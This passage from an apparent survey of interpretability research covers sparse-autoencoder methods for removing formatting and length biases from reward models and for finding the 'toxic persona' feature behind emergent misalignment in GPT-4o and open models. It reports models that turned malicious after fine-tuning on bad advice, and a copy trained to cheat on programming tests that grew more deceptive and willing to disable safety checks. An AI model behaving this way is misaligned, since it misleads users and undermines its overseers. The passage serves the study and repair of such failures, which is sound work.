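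These pairs replace the human judgement used for the biography classifier. Each pair keeps the content fixed and varies the formatting, so a feature whose activation changes within a pair is probably responding to formatting. This method requires someone to identify the cue in advance and be able to write pairs that isolate it.

For each pair $i$ and feature $j$, Sun and colleagues average the feature's strength over all the ordinary tokens in each version and take the difference:

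$$d_{i,j} = \bar z_j(\text{Markdown}_i) - \bar z_j(\text{plain}_i)$$

The mean of $d_{i,j}$ over the 500 pairs measures how strongly the feature responds to formatting, and its variance measures how much the response differs from pair to pair. They rescale both to run from 0 to 1 across all the layers they search, and divide one by the other:

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\bar\mu_j}{\bar\sigma_j + \epsilon}$$

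Here $\bar\mu_j$ is the rescaled mean (the strength), $\bar\sigma_j$ is the rescaled variance (the spread), and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one feature has strength 0.6 and spread 0.2, and another has strength 0.9 and spread 0.6. Ignoring $\epsilon$, their scores are 3 and 1.5, so the steadier feature ranks higher even though its average response is weaker. A feature that responds very strongly to code blocks and not at all to anything else will score lower than one that responds moderately to most kinds of markup.

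Dividing by the spread can give a high score to a feature that barely responds to Markdown. A feature with a strength of 0.05 and a spread of 0.01 scores 5, higher than both other features. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, its score drops to 0.45, compared with 2 and 1.3 for the others. The choice of $\epsilon$ therefore matters more here than it usually does for a constant of this kind.

The score also measures only how a feature responds to Markdown, not how it affects the reward. The ranking for the biography classifier did estimate each feature's effect on the output. Here, only the final test can show that the selected features affect the reward.

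Sun and colleagues keep the ten highest-scoring features out of about 1.3 million, taken from SAEs for ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Many of the ten respond to recognisable markup, though their automatic labels can be misleading. One feature is labelled as relating to data structures and functions in Python, but the passages that activate it most strongly show that it responds to the asterisks and underscores that mark emphasis. The wrong label did no harm because the pairs had already been used to establish what the feature responds to.

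To score a response, they compute the SAE's feature strengths, set the selected ones to zero, and replace the whole activation with the decoder's output, which discards the reconstruction error. Even with no features set to zero, this replacement changed the score by 0.65 to 1.14 on average, depending on the layer. The main results don't include a run with the replacement alone, which would have separated its effect from that of zeroing the ten features.

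### What switching them off achieved

The table shows the mean accuracy, in per cent, of six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows results for a comparison method that subtracts a fixed vector instead of using an SAE.

| RM-Bench split | Original | SteerRM | Fixed vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1 | 83.0 | 41.7 |
| Normal | 74.2 | 73.1 | 52.1 |
| Hard | 46.2 | 53.5 | 60.8 |
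| All three | 69.5 | 69.9 | 51.5 |

Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average, and by at least 3.4 on every model. Easy accuracy fell by 5.1 points, but this matters little, since the reward models had been getting some of those comparisons right because of the formatting. Normal accuracy is a better measure of damage because formatting cannot help or hurt in those comparisons. It fell on all six models, by about one point on average.

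If style had no influence, accuracy would be roughly equal across the three splits. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 41.9 points to 29.5, so about 70 per cent of it remained. Some of the remaining gap must come from length, which SteerRM does not target.

The size of the gain depends on the number and source of the pairs used to choose the features. For the Skywork reward model, accuracy on the Hard split rose by 9.2 points with features chosen from 500 pairs, but by only 1.4 points with features chosen from 100. Sun and colleagues describe 100 pairs as enough for comparable performance, but this is true only of the overall average, not of the Hard split. With pairs taken from RM-Bench itself, seven of the ten features were the same and the gain was 13.2 points.

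They also reused the Skywork features on the other five models. Hard accuracy rose on all of them, but Tulu's accuracy fell from 91.9 to 54.2 per cent on Easy and from 73.8 to 63.4 per cent on Normal. With features chosen for Tulu, it had lost only 5.5 points on Easy and almost nothing on Normal. A list of formatting features that works on one reward model can therefore seriously harm another model's performance, even when both have the same base model.

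Sun and colleagues also tested the method on a model not based on Llama and on a bias other than Markdown. On a reward model built on Gemma 2, with SAEs from Gemma Scope, Hard accuracy rose from 39.1 to 44.8 per cent and Normal accuracy barely changed. To test for a politeness bias, they added phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 plain-text pairs, which cut Skywork's accuracy from 65.5 to 61.0 per cent. Switching off politeness features, chosen in the same way, raised it to 66.0 per cent. This result is encouraging but slight, because the gain is only ten pairs and they give no accuracy for the edited model on the original pairs.

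### Is the autoencoder necessary?

The comparison method in the last column averages the difference between Markdown and plain activations over the same 500 pairs, then subtracts that average from the activations of every response. Sun and colleagues conclude from its poor results that effective debiasing requires sparse decomposition.

That claim is too strong, because subtraction is a weak baseline. It removes the same amount from every response, including plain ones that have no formatting signal to remove. If the rest of the model were linear, both scores in a comparison would shift equally and the ranking would stay the same. Subtracting at several layers also repeats the correction, since the residual stream carries each change forward to later layers. On Skywork, Easy accuracy fell to 20.8 per cent while Hard accuracy rose to 81.5 per cent. The model now preferred plainer answers more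 strongly than it had originally preferred elaborate ones.

Projection is a fairer alternative because it removes only as much as each response has along the direction. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) applied it to the last layer of five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. They used differences in average activations, rather than an SAE, to find one direction each for length, answer position and expressed uncertainty. Removing all three together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. This shows that an edit without an SAE can preserve most of a reward model's general accuracy, but they did not test Markdown, so it does not show that projection would match SteerRM.

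An even simpler alternative would be a short script that strips the markup from both responses before the reward model scores them. This would fail when the user asks for a table or a code block, but switching off formatting features could also cause problems in those cases.

### Why only the first ten layers

Sun and colleagues use SAEs trained on the original Llama model, before it was fine-tuned to score responses. These SAEs reconstruct the reward model's activations well in layers 0 to 9 of 32. In later layers, the reconstruction error grows by orders of magnitude, and replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions makes the score erratic. Sun and colleagues think this happens because fine-tuning changes the later layers more. A later section covers how well SAEs fit a model after fine-tuning.

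The restriction has little downside for Markdown. Most of the top hundred candidates are in layers 1 to 3, and one in layer 0 detects double asterisks. The cue is in the tokens, much as gender was in the pronouns and titles of the biographies. A reader could also find the cue in the politeness test by looking for a few phrases.

Other biases, such as sycophancy, are not visible in any particular token. To detect sycophancy, a model has to compare the user's claim with the answer, and it probably does this in later layers, where these SAEs are least reliable. Matched pairs are also harder to write. One can add or remove flattery without changing an answer's content, but changing agreement to disagreement changes the content too.

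Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion. The five models then favoured the wrong answer 24 to 63 per cent of the time. A linear edit could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or doing other damage. SAE features might separate agreement with right users from agreement with wrong ones where a single direction cannot, but SteerRM was tested only on surface cues in the text, so its results give little reason to expect this.

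### When one bias replaces another

Even after a bias is cleanly removed from a reward model, it remains uncertain what a chatbot will learn from the corrected score. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama chatbot by reinforcement learning and subtracted from the reward a penalty for each token in a response. As intended, the penalty cut the average response from 204 to 170 tokens. But the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy.

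They call this reward bias substitution. It can happen because the cues are correlated. Expressions of doubt take up words, so a penalty on length discourages them, and reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound confident. A fixed penalty is a harsher intervention than switching off features, because it rewards brevity instead of ignoring length. The experiment therefore shows that substitution can happen, but not how often it would follow an SAE edit.

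Lamparth and colleagues also prove that an ordinary benchmark cannot detect the problem. In the standard account of this kind of training, the finished chatbot gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the chatbot before training and $\beta$ controls how closely it must stay to that starting point. A benchmark scores a fixed set of responses, which need not resemble the ones the finished chatbot will write. Lamparth and colleagues construct four starting chatbots that share the same reward model, the same correction and the same benchmark results. After training, one improves cleanly, one improves but picks up another bias, one exchanges one bias for another without improving, and one simply gets worse. Knowing the true quality of every response in the benchmark would not help to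 tell them apart.

RM-Bench is a benchmark of this type, and Sun and colleagues did not train a chatbot on their edited scores. The gain of 7.3 points shows that the reward models rank the benchmark's responses better, but not that they would train a better chatbot. This gap is common in work on correcting such biases. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works, and none had measured enough to rule out substitution. They recommend using the edited reward to train or select responses, starting from at least two different chatbots, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality.

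### Deciding what the features mean in advance

If biases are linked, it makes sense to edit several at once. *HARVE* (2026) reports that removing a set of directions associated with reward hacking worked better than removing only the style-related ones. The method edits only the reward head, the vector $w$ whose dot product with the model's final activation $h$ gives the score, up to a constant.

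In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) also edit the reward head, but they assign labels before training. They reserve one coordinate for each of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. Labelling usually comes after training. For example, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model built on SAE features, which GPT-4o labelled after reading the passages where each feature was active.

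The encoder and decoder train on the difference between the activations for a chosen and a rejected response. The loss has the usual terms for reconstruction and sparsity, and it also pushes each reserved coordinate to track a measurement of its attribute, such as the difference in word count. For every attribute except hedging, the loss also uses rewritten responses, so that lengthening an answer, for example, has to move the length coordinate in the right direction. One extra coordinate absorbs changes that all rewriting tends to introduce.

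Liu, Miao and colleagues then look for the direction in which the final activation varies with attribute $a$, and reduce the reward head's dependence on it:

$$C_a = \mathrm{Cov}(h, z_a), \qquad w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C_a}{C_a \cdot C_a}\,C_a$$

Here $z_a$ is the strength of the coordinate for attribute $a$. With $\lambda = 1$, the new score has zero covariance with the coordinate. For each attribute, they choose the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than two points. Given a new data set, they rank the attributes by how much each one affects its scores, which doesn't require knowing the right answers, and combine up to four edits.

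The table gives mean accuracy in per cent over five reward models. The middle column shows results for an ordinary SAE trained on the same data. After training it, Liu, Miao and colleagues matched each attribute to the most strongly correlated feature.

| | Original | Matched after training | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard split | 52.5 | 57.5 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 40.3 | 50.8 |
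| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 68.1 | 73.9 |

The reserved coordinates had an average correlation of 0.55 with their attributes, compared with 0.26 for the matched features. This suggests that an ordinary SAE often has no single feature for a concept someone wants to remove. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, so a reward model that always chose the shorter one would score 100 per cent. The two-point limit on ordinary preference data is the main protection against such overcorrection.

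The choice of direction mattered even more. When Liu, Miao and colleagues made a single edit along the decoder's direction for the attribute, the kind of direction that feature ablation removes, the average gains on the three benchmarks were about half a point each. With the covariance direction they were 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points. Writing the activation as a sum of features, as in the first section, suggests why:

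$$C_a = \mathrm{Var}(z_a)\,v_a + \sum_{i \neq a} \mathrm{Cov}(z_i, z_a)\,v_i + \mathrm{Cov}(\epsilon, z_a)$$

The covariance direction includes the attribute's own direction $v_a$, plus components for other properties that tend to accompany the attribute. This makes the edit more powerful but less selective. For example, if longer answers also tend to be better, the edit removes some of the reward for quality along with the reward for length.

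Reserving coordinates for listed cues also removes the chance of noticing unlisted ones. However, BiasReducer has some of the evidence that SteerRM lacks. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained a Qwen chatbot and a Llama chatbot, once on a reward model's original scores and once on its edited scores. A language-model judge found less needless verbosity with the edited scores (0.58 against 0.74 for Qwen, 0.55 against 0.70 for Llama) and less sycophancy (0.04 against 0.08, and 0.03 against 0.11). Quality rose slightly for Qwen and was unchanged for Llama. The main results for these runs do not include stated confidence, which rose when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length.

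## GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad advice, and the "toxic persona" feature

Sun and colleagues knew they were looking for Markdown, so they could write pairs of answers that differed in almost nothing else. Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways that nobody would think to write pairs for. In 2025, Betley and co-authors fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment.

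OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example in which a user needs money quickly and asks for ten ideas. Ordinary GPT-4o suggests freelance work and selling valuables. A copy fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance starts its list with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched for the features behind this change. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and personal finance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set, and others on secure and insecure code.

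Each model answered 44 test prompts, and its misalignment score is the percentage of answers that a GPT-4o grader judged to show harmful intent or to promote illegal or unethical acts. The original GPT-4o scored 0. The models trained on wrong advice scored between 56 and 71 per cent, and the one trained on insecure code scored 20 per cent. Training on correct answers in the same fields did not cause misalignment.

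The training data consisted of wrong advice about cars, but that is a poor description of what the model learned. Wang and colleagues hoped the change in the model's activations would reveal a concept that covers both the bad advice and the bank robbery.

### Comparing the model before and after

Their SAE has 2.1 million features and keeps the 64 strongest on each token. They trained it on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, the version before any chat training, because they expected the concepts that shape generalisation to form during pretraining. They then apply the same SAE to the activations of both the original chat model and the fine-tuned one, so feature 500, for example, has the same direction in both models and its strengths are comparable. The drawback is that the method can only find features the base model already had, so it would miss any new direction that fine-tuning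 created.

The search, which they call model diffing, has four steps:

1. Run both models on the 44 test prompts and average each feature's strength over all the tokens, leaving out the system message (the standing instructions at the top of a chat). Subtract the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's.
2. Rank the features by how much they rose, averaged over the nine models trained on obviously wrong advice or insecure code. A feature's number is its rank, so #10 had the tenth-largest rise.
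3. Take the 1,000 features that rose most and steer the original GPT-4o with each one in turn. Keep the 40 that produce the most misalignment, find the best steering strength for each, and keep the strongest ten.
4. Label those that pass, by reading the texts where they are most active.

The third step needs a limit on strength, because a hard enough push in almost any direction makes a model produce nonsense, and the highest-ranked features might otherwise be the ones that damage the model most. In the first pass, Wang and colleagues used a strength of 0.4, meaning that the added vector is 40 per cent as long as a typical activation at that layer. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation, this turns the activation by about 22 degrees, which is a large change. For the 40 remaining features, they tried every strength from 0.05 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05 and used the highest at which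 no more than 10 per cent of the answers were garbled or off-topic.

Steering mattered much more than the initial ranking, which numbered features by how much they rose. The ten features with the strongest steering effects were #10, #89, #31, #55, #340, #274, #401, #249, #269 and #573, so none of the nine features that rose most made the list. A large rise shows that fine-tuning affected a feature, but it is weak evidence that the feature affects the behaviour. The next section covers rankings that estimate that effect directly.

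### Steering in both directions

Wang and colleagues call a feature causally relevant if steering the original model towards it causes misalignment and steering the fine-tuned model away from it reduces misalignment.

Either test can mislead on its own. Adding a feature for violent fiction might make the original model write violent answers even if the fine-tuned model doesn't use that feature. Subtracting a feature that the model needs to give any advice would reduce good advice as well as bad.

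Feature #10 had the strongest effect. Steering it up raised GPT-4o's misalignment score from 0 to 57 per cent, about the same as the least misaligned of the models trained on wrong advice. Adding one fixed vector at one layer therefore had roughly the same effect as fine-tuning on thousands of examples. But OpenAI reports that steered answers are sometimes incoherent or break off, and calls steering a "blunt instrument" compared with the subtler changes that fine-tuning can make.

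Steering down worked less evenly, reducing misalignment in all the fine-tuned models but more in some than in others. Wang and colleagues give these results only as charts. According to OpenAI, misalignment almost disappeared from the model trained on insecure code, but some remained in the model trained on bad legal advice.

A likely reason is that the misalignment has several components. Wang and colleagues tested the models on a wider range of prompts and scored each type of bad behaviour separately. Steering with #10 led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas steering with #31, a sarcasm feature, did produce factual errors. Steering with a single feature never reproduced the mix of behaviours seen in any fine-tuned model. Training on obviously wrong answers strengthened #55, a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and models trained this way gave more absurd replies.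 Training on subtly wrong answers strengthened #249, which responds to understatement. Subtracting #10 leaves these other features mostly in place, because their directions overlap little with its own. The dot product of #10's direction with those of the other nine is at most 0.20.

Steering down also differs from ablation because it can push the activations' component along #10 well below its level before fine-tuning. The experiment shows that steering away from #10 suppresses the behaviour, but not that setting #10 to zero or restoring its original strength would be enough.

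### How feature #10 got its label

In text like that used for pre-training, feature #10 activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's examples are a wartime transcript in which German airmen joke about firing on a crowd, a schemer in fan fiction, and a man boasting about his system for seducing women. The feature stays active over long stretches of such speech, and its peaks often don't fall on the most incriminating words, which makes it harder to interpret than the biography features.

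In a public collection of real chats, #10 is strongest on passages that users had flagged as offensive and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot ignore its rules. Some jailbreaks tell the model to play a character who has no rules, while others use a different pretext, such as historical research. Wang and colleagues took 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary ones, and had another model, o3-mini, pick out those that described a rule-breaking character in detail. The peak strength of #10 was higher on one of these prompts than on an ordinary prompt in 96 per cent of comparisons, and higher than on another kind of jailbreak in 93 per cent.

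They also compared #10's direction with the vectors that the model uses to choose its next token. The closest tokens included "killing", "attackers" and "executions", but also "allot". Finally, they steered the model with #10 and found that it wrote like a comically evil character. When offered one wish, it responded with a request for unlimited control over everyone's lives.

Wang and colleagues concluded from this that #10 represents a kind of character, and named it the "toxic persona" feature. The evidence that it is related to toxic speech is strong, because the texts, the tokens and the steered answers all support it. The evidence that it represents a character, rather than toxicity in general, is weaker. It comes mainly from the jailbreak comparison, and a prompt that describes a transgressive character at length may well contain more toxic language than one presented as being about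 history. The character interpretation also has some support from outside the SAE. When they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for insecure code, its written reasoning sometimes included references to taking on a "bad boy persona".

The label also suggests why such narrow data has such a broad effect. During pre-training, the model learned to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. A malicious character would give bad advice about cars, so strengthening that character helps the model fit the training data, but it also brings out the character's other behaviour.

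Wang and colleagues tested part of this account without fine-tuning, by steering the original model with #10 and measuring its loss on each data set. The loss fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Training on wrong advice therefore directly rewards an increase in #10, even if nothing else in the model changes.

### Telling misaligned models from aligned ones

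The rise in feature #10's activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, regardless of field, and a single test prompt was usually enough. This is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the ranking that put #10 on the shortlist was based on nine of the misaligned models. The models trained on subtly wrong answers are a fairer test, though their training data came from the same pipeline and used the same questions.

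Models trained on mixtures of good and bad data provide more convincing evidence. When only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, the activation of feature #10 had already risen noticeably, while the misalignment score was still 0. Misalignment appeared once bad examples made up 25 per cent of the health data or 75 per cent of the code. Monitoring #10 would therefore have revealed a problem before testing with the 44 prompts did.

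Feature #10 also became more active in a copy of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tests. That model scored 0 for misalignment too, but it was more deceptive and more willing to disable safety checks than a copy trained on honest solutions. The rise in #10 was therefore a useful warning, even though #10 did not fully explain what had gone wrong. Steering with #10 did not increase deception on one of the tests, which measured whether a model pretended to have used tools it lacked.

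A monitor built on #10 would have missed the problem in other models. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on answers written by people made it somewhat misaligned and often incoherent, whether the answers were good or bad, but #10 was not very active in these models. Wang and colleagues think this is a separate effect, in which garbled replies are occasionally malicious enough for the grader to count them as misaligned.

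The search was also easier because the 44 prompts were chosen to bring out the misalignment. To see how much this helped, Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking on 100 examples from each training set instead. Feature #10 came 58th and the three strongest sarcasm features came between 45th and 73rd, so someone reading the top hundred labels would have seen all four. Two of the ten strongest features dropped out of the top 1,000. But this replaces only the ranking. The steering tests still need a behaviour to measure, and someone who does not yet know what is wrong with a model would not know what to measure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was an easy case, with a conspicuous behaviour and a short round of fine-tuning.

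### Features that fell

The original search considered only features whose activation rose after fine-tuning. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examines the 1,000 features whose activation fell most, numbered backwards from #−1. It also reverses the steering test, steering up to restore a feature in the misaligned models and steering down to suppress it in the original GPT-4o.

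Restoring #−1, the feature that had fallen most, brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 per cent in every misaligned model. No other feature had this effect. Several others reduced misalignment, but all of them made the answers less coherent.

OpenAI calls #−1 the "assistant persona" feature, based on evidence similar to that for #10's label. In web text, #−1 responds to instructional and explanatory writing. In chats, it is strongest on the last token of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and no other feature is as active there. OpenAI also had GPT-5 compare steered answers. GPT-5 described answers with the feature steered up as clear, neutral and practical, and answers with it steered down as creative, abstract and whimsical. Most of the other features that helped relate to answering questions or giving advice.

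Suppressing these features in the original model had much less effect. Many of the features that were best at restoring alignment could cause little or no misalignment. OpenAI therefore distinguishes features that drive misalignment, such as #10, from features that protect against it. One plausible explanation is that weakening the assistant's usual manner does not determine what replaces it. The answers may just become whimsical unless something like #10 makes them malicious.

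A search that ranks only the features whose activation rose will miss the protective features, including the one that worked best as a remedy. Also ranking those whose activation fell would not be enough, because the two-way test would reject many of them for failing to cause the behaviour in the original model. Ablation, the usual edit, would be wrong for any that passed, because it can only weaken a feature further and these need strengthening.

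Protective features can be tested in only one direction, which gives weaker evidence about the cause. The second-strongest of the features that fell, #−66, responds to obituaries and other sad news. The drop in this feature is unlikely to be why GPT-4o recommended bank robbery. Pushing any model firmly towards a sober tone probably makes villainous responses less likely. The same may be partly true of #−1, since a strong push towards practical advice could mask the change that fine-tuning made without reversing it.

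It is also uncertain whether restoring protective features is generally a better remedy than suppressing harmful ones. Wang and colleagues included early results for #−1 in a revision of their paper, and they point out that the comparison favours #−1. They selected features whose activation fell, such as #−1, by how well they repaired misaligned models, but selected #10 and its neighbours by how well they misaligned an aligned model.

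### The same search in open models

GPT-4o's weights and its SAE are not public, so outsiders cannot check these results directly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the search on four open models with public SAEs. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful medical, legal or computer security advice and another on good advice in the same field. Comparing the two copies with each other, instead of with the original model, cancels out changes caused by the subject matter.

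They took the 200 features that rose most in each field, read their labels, and picked about 30 per model that seemed related to themes such as jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm. The table shows how many of these caused misalignment when steered up, and compares the strongest one with fine-tuning. The percentages are the share of answers to eight open-ended questions that were misaligned. Steering had the same 10 per cent limit on incoherence.

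| Model | Features that caused misalignment | Strongest feature, steered up | Highest after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | 62.1 | 35.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | 35.0 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | 24.6 | 27.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | 16.3 | 26.7 |

The strongest feature in Gemma 3 closely resembles #10. It responds to attempts to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" version of itself, and steering with it makes the assistant declare itself harmful and describe cruel plans. So the main finding does not depend on GPT-4o, although it is much clearer in Gemma than in Qwen.

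Vetter and colleagues also tested whether the labels helped them choose features. For three of the models, they steered with 50 random features from the same pool of 200. At its best coherent setting, the average random feature produced misaligned answers 0.06 to 0.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the features chosen by label. Reading the labels therefore made them much more likely to find a feature that caused misalignment, although four out of five of the chosen features still did nothing. How much a feature rose did not predict its effect, which is consistent with #1 to #9 being absent from the GPT-4o list.

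How much misalignment a feature caused also did not predict how well it could repair a misaligned model. The features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to repair misaligned versions of those models across all three fields. Steering down a different Gemma 2 feature, which produces megalomaniac declarations, cut misalignment to about 1 per cent. Restoring features whose activation had fallen worked about as well as suppressing harmful ones. In the Llama model trained on medical advice, for example, strengthening a feature for claims about the assistant's role reduced misaligned answers from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent. Neither method made the models more coherent, and the models trained on security advice were the hardest to repair.

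### Tracing the features back to data

If the persona features exist before fine-tuning, the model must have learned them from its pre-training text. Vetter and colleagues looked for the kind of text responsible. They used a million web documents from an open collection as a stand-in for the four models' training data, which the companies behind the models have not published. For each of 23 features that caused misalignment, they ranked the documents by the feature's average strength across each document.

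The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, often from fan sites, and accounts of coercion and control, some written by victims. Features related to sarcasm activated on documents with a mocking tone, whatever their topic. Much of this text is not harmful in itself and would remain if a filter removed only harmful documents from the pre-training data.

A document that activates a feature may have played no part in creating it, and these documents may not have been in the models' training data. Vetter and colleagues could not afford to test this directly by pre-training a model without the documents, so they fine-tuned each model on the documents that ranked highest for one of its features. The feature's activation rose in 21 of 23 cases, but the models did not become coherently misaligned. Even after another model had cleaned up the documents and paired them with suitable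 questions, the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 per cent, from a model that was incoherent 32 per cent of the time.

The results were different when GPT-4o-mini used the same documents as inspiration for new questions and answers. Fine-tuning on a thousand of these pairs made Gemma 3 misaligned in 10.4 per cent of its answers, with incoherence just under 10 per cent. Pairs inspired by random documents led to only 4.0 per cent misaligned answers, so the content matters as well as the format. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the pairs may attach an existing character to the assistant's role, and that web text does not do this because nobody in it is answering as the assistant. They could not tell whether the effect came from the question-and-answer format or from a model having written the text.

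For someone who has to repair a model, the fine-tuning examples are a more practical target, because deleting them and training again is feasible. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, estimate how much each example contributed to the reading along a chosen direction $v$:

$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L(z)$ is the loss on training example $z$, and $f_v(x)$ is the reading along $v$ on a test prompt $x$. The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the training loss and describes how the weights would settle after a small change. The result approximates how much the reading would increase if $z$ counted for slightly more in training. Ordinary influence functions, an older method, have the same form but measure the effect on the loss for one particular answer, so they tend to favour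 examples that share words with that answer.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on four data sets, each half harmless and half bad, and ranked the examples by their influence on a direction for "evil". Removing the top examples and retraining reduced the model's evil score on all four data sets, more reliably than ordinary influence functions did. Training only on the top examples increased the score. With insecure code, the full mixture had raised it to only about 1 out of 100, but the selected examples raised it roughly tenfold.

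The calculation takes about 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, not counting the time to estimate $H$. Taking the dot product of $v$ with each example's activation instead takes 57 seconds. This shortcut did well when the training data resembled the test, as with bad medical advice, but sometimes failed completely on mathematical errors, where nothing in the text looks evil. On ordinary human-written chats, it was the best of all the methods. Training on the safest 5 per cent of these chats gave the same instruction-following score as training on all of them, and lowered the evil score from 2.3 to 0.8.

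SAE features have a smaller role here than the method allows. The "evil" direction in the main experiments came from earlier work that did not use an SAE. Kowal and colleagues used SAE features to group the training examples, so a person could see what the influential ones had in common. For one answer about revenge, ordinary influence functions pointed to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food, while their own method pointed to slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The SAE belonged to a Gemma model, while the model under study was Qwen, so the features classify the text but don't show how Qwen represents it.

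### Retraining on good examples

Wang and colleagues also found a remedy that doesn't require features. They took a GPT-4o model that gave misaligned answers 17.7 per cent of the time after training on insecure code, and fine-tuned it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, the rate fell to 0.1 per cent, or a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5 per cent.

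This is a strong baseline for feature editing to beat. It needs at most a few hundred good examples, and the repaired model then runs without further intervention, whereas steering must be applied whenever the model is used. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), discussed in a later section, tries a third approach, which is to prevent fine-tuning from strengthening the features.

This was a fairly easy test, however, because the model trained on insecure code was much less misaligned than those trained on bad advice. Wang and colleagues do not claim that light retraining would cure other kinds of misalignment. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to normal after 180 steps of training. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so it had partly kept the behaviour it was first trained on. In that model, the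 activation of feature #10 had fallen but was still above its original level, even though the misaligned answers had almost disappeared.

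## Choosing features by their estimated effect on the output

A feature can change a great deal during fine-tuning without causing the unwanted behaviour. In the GPT-4o search, Wang and colleagues therefore steered with each of the thousand features whose activations rose most, to check whether it caused the behaviour. Steering with all 2.1 million would have taken far too much compute, so they did not test any feature outside that thousand, however much it contributed.

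Choosing features by the text that activates them has a similar weakness. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave features of two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. Both scores use the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, they strengthened the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how likely the 20 tokens became.

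Features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Strengthening it had no useful effect, and eventually the model broke down and repeated the word "school". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair. Input scores were high mainly in the first half of the model, and output scores mainly in the last third.

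On AxBench, a steering benchmark, discarding features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, but they compare their filtered features with an earlier group's lower SAE scores, so the filter accounts for only part of that gain. Computing output scores also takes a separate run for every feature, which is practical for 16,000 features but not for millions.

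### Attribution from paired answers

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimate the effect of every feature at once, using only the misbehaving model. They find prompts that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, and sample one answer of each kind. Then they estimate how much each feature's activity on the prompt made the bad answer more likely.

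As in the biography experiment, they measure a feature's effect by how much the loss on an answer rises without it. But they return the reading along the feature's direction to its average, instead of setting the feature's strength to zero. Let $a_t$ be the activation on token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$, and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $a_t$. The linear estimate is

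$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

The first factor measures how much a small change along the direction would affect the answer, and the second measures how far the reading is from its average.

The table applies the formula to four invented features on a prompt that led to a hostile answer.

| Feature | Gradient along $d_i$ | Reading relative to average | Attribution |
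|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | −0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Medical vocabulary | −0.02 | 6 | 0.12 |
| Violent fiction | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Caution | 0.5 | −2 | 1.0 |

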